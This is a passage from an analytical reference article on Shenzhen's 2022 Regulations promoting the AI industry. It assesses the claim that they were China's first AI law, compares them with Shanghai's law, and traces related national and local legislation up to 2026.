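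Companies had those eight weeks between official publication and entry into force to prepare. The digital economy law and new rules on foreign investment took effect on the same day as the AI law, 1 November, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022). That date is also Shenzhen Entrepreneurs' Day.

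## Whether it was China's first AI law

In the official explanation of the Regulations, which CSET translated, Shenzhen officials called them "China's first special legislation for the AI industry". "Special" seems to mean devoted to a single subject and does not refer to the special economic zone. The claim covers only laws about AI as an industry, so an earlier law on driverless cars or recommendation algorithms would not disprove it.

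The officials supported the claim only by writing that China had no such law at the national level, and did not mention other provinces and cities. But no earlier local law on the AI industry has turned up, so the claim is probably correct as they worded it.

### How the press reported the claim

Publications were calling the law a "first" more than a year before it was adopted. China Briefing used the word in a headline about the June 2021 draft, and China Justice Observer did the same in August 2021, just after the Standing Committee finished taking comments.

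After the vote, Shenzhen Daily called the law "China's first special legislation on the industry", which was close to the official wording. The South China Morning Post called it the first local regulation dedicated to boosting AI development. That described the law's rank more precisely, but the newspaper said the Shenzhen government had passed it, when the city's legislature had. Tech Wire Asia (2022) also wrote of a "first-ever local regulation".

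Later versions of the claim were less precise. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) called the Regulations the first local-level regulation "to standardize" the AI industry, which makes them sound mostly about control when they are mostly about support. Shenzhen Daily's *Govt., corporate officials discuss SZ's AI future* (2024) said Shenzhen was the first Chinese city "to pass a local regulation", in November 2022. Taken literally, this is false, since Chinese cities had been passing local regulations for decades. The month is also wrong, because the law took effect in November but was passed earlier.

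### Shenzhen and Shanghai

Shanghai's AI law is the only other serious candidate for China's first. The city's legislature adopted it on 22 September 2022, 23 days after Shenzhen adopted its regulations, but it took effect on 1 October, 31 days before Shenzhen's.

Shenzhen officials published their claim in early September, before Shanghai had voted on its law, so no competing law had an earlier adoption or effective date. By 2 November, when Shenzhen Daily reported that the "first special legislation of its kind in China" had taken effect, Shanghai's law had been in force for a month. Shenzhen had still adopted its law first, as the newspaper said, but a reader could easily have concluded that no Chinese city had an AI industry law in force before that week.

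Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) describes Shanghai's law as "China's first provincial-level one in the AI sector". Shanghai is one of four Chinese cities that rank as provinces, and Shenzhen is not, so this description is compatible with the claim that Shenzhen's law came first.

The English text of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that Shanghai's law is very similar to Shenzhen's.

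| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 30 August 2022 | 22 September 2022 |
| In force | 1 November 2022 | 1 October 2022 |
| Length | 73 articles | 72 articles |
| High-risk AI | Advance assessment and risk warning | A list of products and services, with compliance review |
| Lower-risk AI | Advance disclosure and later tracking | Advance disclosure and later control |
| Detailed procedures | Left to the city government | Left to the city government |
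| Ethics body | Committee that also assesses and supervises companies | Expert committee that advises and assesses risks |
| Explaining algorithms that affect the public interest | Required | Encouraged |
| Penalties for forbidden conduct | Refers to national laws | No penalty article |

Shenzhen's law is slightly stricter on algorithms and ethics, but Shanghai's goes further in some other areas. The Shanghai law has an article on AI in hiring and promotion, which forbids discriminatory conditions, and another on biometric identification. It also lets public buyers skip open bidding for innovative products if they get approval, while Shenzhen dropped its proposal to favour AI products in procurement.

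Shanghai's drafters could have read Shenzhen's 2021 draft, which had been public for over a year, but they could hardly have copied the adopted text in 23 days. Shanghai defines AI as "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that simulate and extend human intelligence, which is closer to Shenzhen's draft definition than to its adopted one. But both cities also worked from the same national AI plan, and no source documents any borrowing.

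### Earlier rules on particular uses of AI

If a law on a single use of AI counts as an AI law, Shenzhen had already made one. Its connected-vehicle regulations took effect on 1 August 2022, three months before the AI law. According to *Shenzhen Special Economic Zone Intelligent Connected Vehicle Management Regulations adopted*, from the online database Digital Policy Alert, they restrict where people may test or use driverless cars, and allow only cars that meet safety standards and appear in a product catalogue. They also set out when a driver must take over and who is responsible for an accident. Digital Policy Alert wrongly names the city's Transport Bureau as the body that adopted them.

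The national rules on recommendation algorithms came even earlier. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and three other agencies issued them at the end of 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover the systems that choose which videos, news or products a person sees online, and they require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

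Global Times correctly calls these "departmental rules". Central government ministries and agencies issue departmental rules (部门规章), which apply nationwide within the issuing body's field. Local legislatures pass local regulations, which apply only in their own territory. Neither type automatically outranks the other. Under China's Legislation Law, if the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council gives an opinion. It can decide in favour of the local regulation on its own, but if it favours the departmental rule, it must ask the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to decide.

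The official claim holds despite both cases, because neither set of rules is about the AI industry as a whole. Calling Shenzhen's Regulations "China's first AI law" is accurate only if "AI law" means a law that covers AI in general. In the strict Chinese sense, the Regulations are not a "law" (法律), because only the national legislature or its standing committee can make one.

### Duties, prohibitions and penalties

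Most of the 73 articles encourage or support things such as computing centres, university courses or insurance for AI products. Many sentences in CSET's English version begin "We shall encourage", which sounds like a command but does not oblige anyone to do anything specific.

Some articles give the city government specific tasks. Under Article 43, the Bureau of Industry and Information Technology must regularly publish a list of situations in which public bodies or companies want AI products, so that suppliers can offer solutions. Article 62 requires the bureau to report to the public in the first half of each year on how it carried out the previous year's AI plan. The Regulations do not specify what happens if the bureau misses the deadline.

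Companies must train staff, explain algorithms and assess risks. Article 33 also requires anyone engaged in AI research or applications to remove identifying marks from legally obtained personal data before passing it to others, unless other laws provide otherwise. CSET translates the Chinese term for this (去标志化) as "anonymize", which is probably too strong. China's Personal Information Protection Law distinguishes anonymisation, which nobody can reverse, from de-identification, which someone with extra information can, and the term in Article 33 is closer to de-identification.

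Article 72 lists seven kinds of forbidden conduct, including the illegal use of deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for technology such as deepfakes. It refers violations to national laws, whose penalties can be severe. For example, the personal information law bans unreasonable price differences produced by automated decisions, and a serious violation can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. But that penalty predates the Regulations and would apply without them.

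The reference to national law also leaves a gap. It applies to violations of "the preceding paragraph", which lists the forbidden conduct. The duty to assess risks is in the paragraph before that, so Article 72 attaches no consequence when a company breaks the Regulations by never carrying out an assessment. The articles on training and on explaining algorithms attach no consequence either. Under Article 70, people can report violations to the Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, but the Regulations set no fine for the bureau to impose.

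Shenzhen's Standing Committee could have created new penalties in the Regulations but did not, which fits the law's emphasis on promotion. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a local regulation can create most kinds of penalty, apart from detention and the loss of a business licence, while a departmental rule can generally create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. The Cyberspace Administration used this narrower power to include fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in its algorithm rules. Those rules have a better claim to be an early AI law than the Regulations do, if the test is whether a law creates enforceable new duties.

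### The ethics committee and the delegated measures

After the law passed, the city government still had to set up the ethics committee (Article 65) and write the measures on graded supervision (Article 66), with no deadline for either.

Searches in Chinese and English in December 2026 found no announcement of the committee and no text of the measures. Officials could still have formed a committee through an internal notice, or put rules on graded supervision into a document with a different title. But companies need to read the measures to follow them, so the lack of a public text is stronger evidence of inaction than the lack of news about a committee.

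In March 2025, Shenzhen's Longgang District set up what Shenzhen Government Online describes as China's first dedicated AI and robotics administration. This district body is separate from the committee, and its work is much broader than ethics. It coordinates industrial planning, investment services and safety management.

National rules have since addressed some of the same issues. On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics review for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The earlier draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to set up ethics review committees or pay for outside review. This makes each organisation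 responsible for its own review, instead of a city committee. Article 65 says Shenzhen should set up its committee in accordance with national regulations on AI governance, so officials may have been waiting for rules like these, though nothing on record confirms it.

A national standards committee also released a draft national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications on 15 July 2026. It is close to what Article 66 left to the city. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication. If the standard is adopted, Shenzhen will have less reason to write its own grading system.

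The same searches found no amendment to the Regulations. A legal database's copy of the text from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress was marked as in force in April 2024, but that does not establish whether the Regulations have changed since. The Standing Committee did amend a related law, the connected-vehicle regulations, on 25 May 2026, according to an announcement by the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress in the city gazette.

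Shenzhen has also added AI provisions outside the 2022 law. Its revised small business law, in force from 1 November 2026, supports communities of "one-person companies" that rely on AI, with help on computing power, data, financing and legal advice. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *力挺人工智能“一人公司”社区发展！* (2026), the revised law also gives small firms priority, other things being equal, when the city offers chances to test and demonstrate AI products. The 2022 law already covers testing and demonstration, so a company now has to read both laws.

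### National legislation and later local laws

China still has no comprehensive national AI law. In June 2023, Global Times reported that the State Council expected to send a draft to the national legislature that year. In October 2025, lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, effective 1 January 2026. The article covers support for research and infrastructure as well as ethics and risk monitoring, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025).

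In March 2026, Zhao Leji, head of the national legislature's standing committee, presented its annual work report, which included several items on emerging industries (China Daily, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, 2026). On AI, the committee promised only to step up research on legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council went further in its agenda, calling for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. Neither body gave a date for a vote in these reports.

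Other local legislatures have also taken up AI regulation. Nanjing's legislature first reviewed a 62-article draft in June 2026, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (2026). Xiamen, also a special economic zone, followed on 26 August with a draft that includes graded supervision, according to Xiamen Daily (2026). Guangdong province had opened its own AI regulation for comment by September, according to the provincial news site Southcn (2026).

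Guangzhou's draft is the furthest along of these. The city took comments from 17 August to 18 September, and Yicai (2026) reported that a third review and vote would follow in October. Like Shenzhen's law, the draft combines "inclusive and prudent" supervision with risk grading and a list of prohibited conduct. Some of its prohibitions are more specific than Shenzhen's. For example, Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reported that it would ban running AI for automated driving or medical assistance without an effective way to intervene for safety.

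None of the reports on the Nanjing, Xiamen and Guangzhou drafts mentions Shenzhen as a model. The phrases these drafts share with Shenzhen's law are weak evidence of borrowing, because Shanghai's law has a similar structure and "inclusive and prudent" is standard in Chinese policy. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state-run news magazine, treats local AI laws in general as scouting the way for future safety rules. The central government gave Shenzhen this role in 2020, but that is not evidence that national drafters have used Shenzhen's text.

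The clearest sign of the Regulations' influence is in Shenzhen. In 2026, the city's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology revised its rules for funding AI projects, and Article 3 of those rules defines AI in the same terms as Article 2 of the Regulations.
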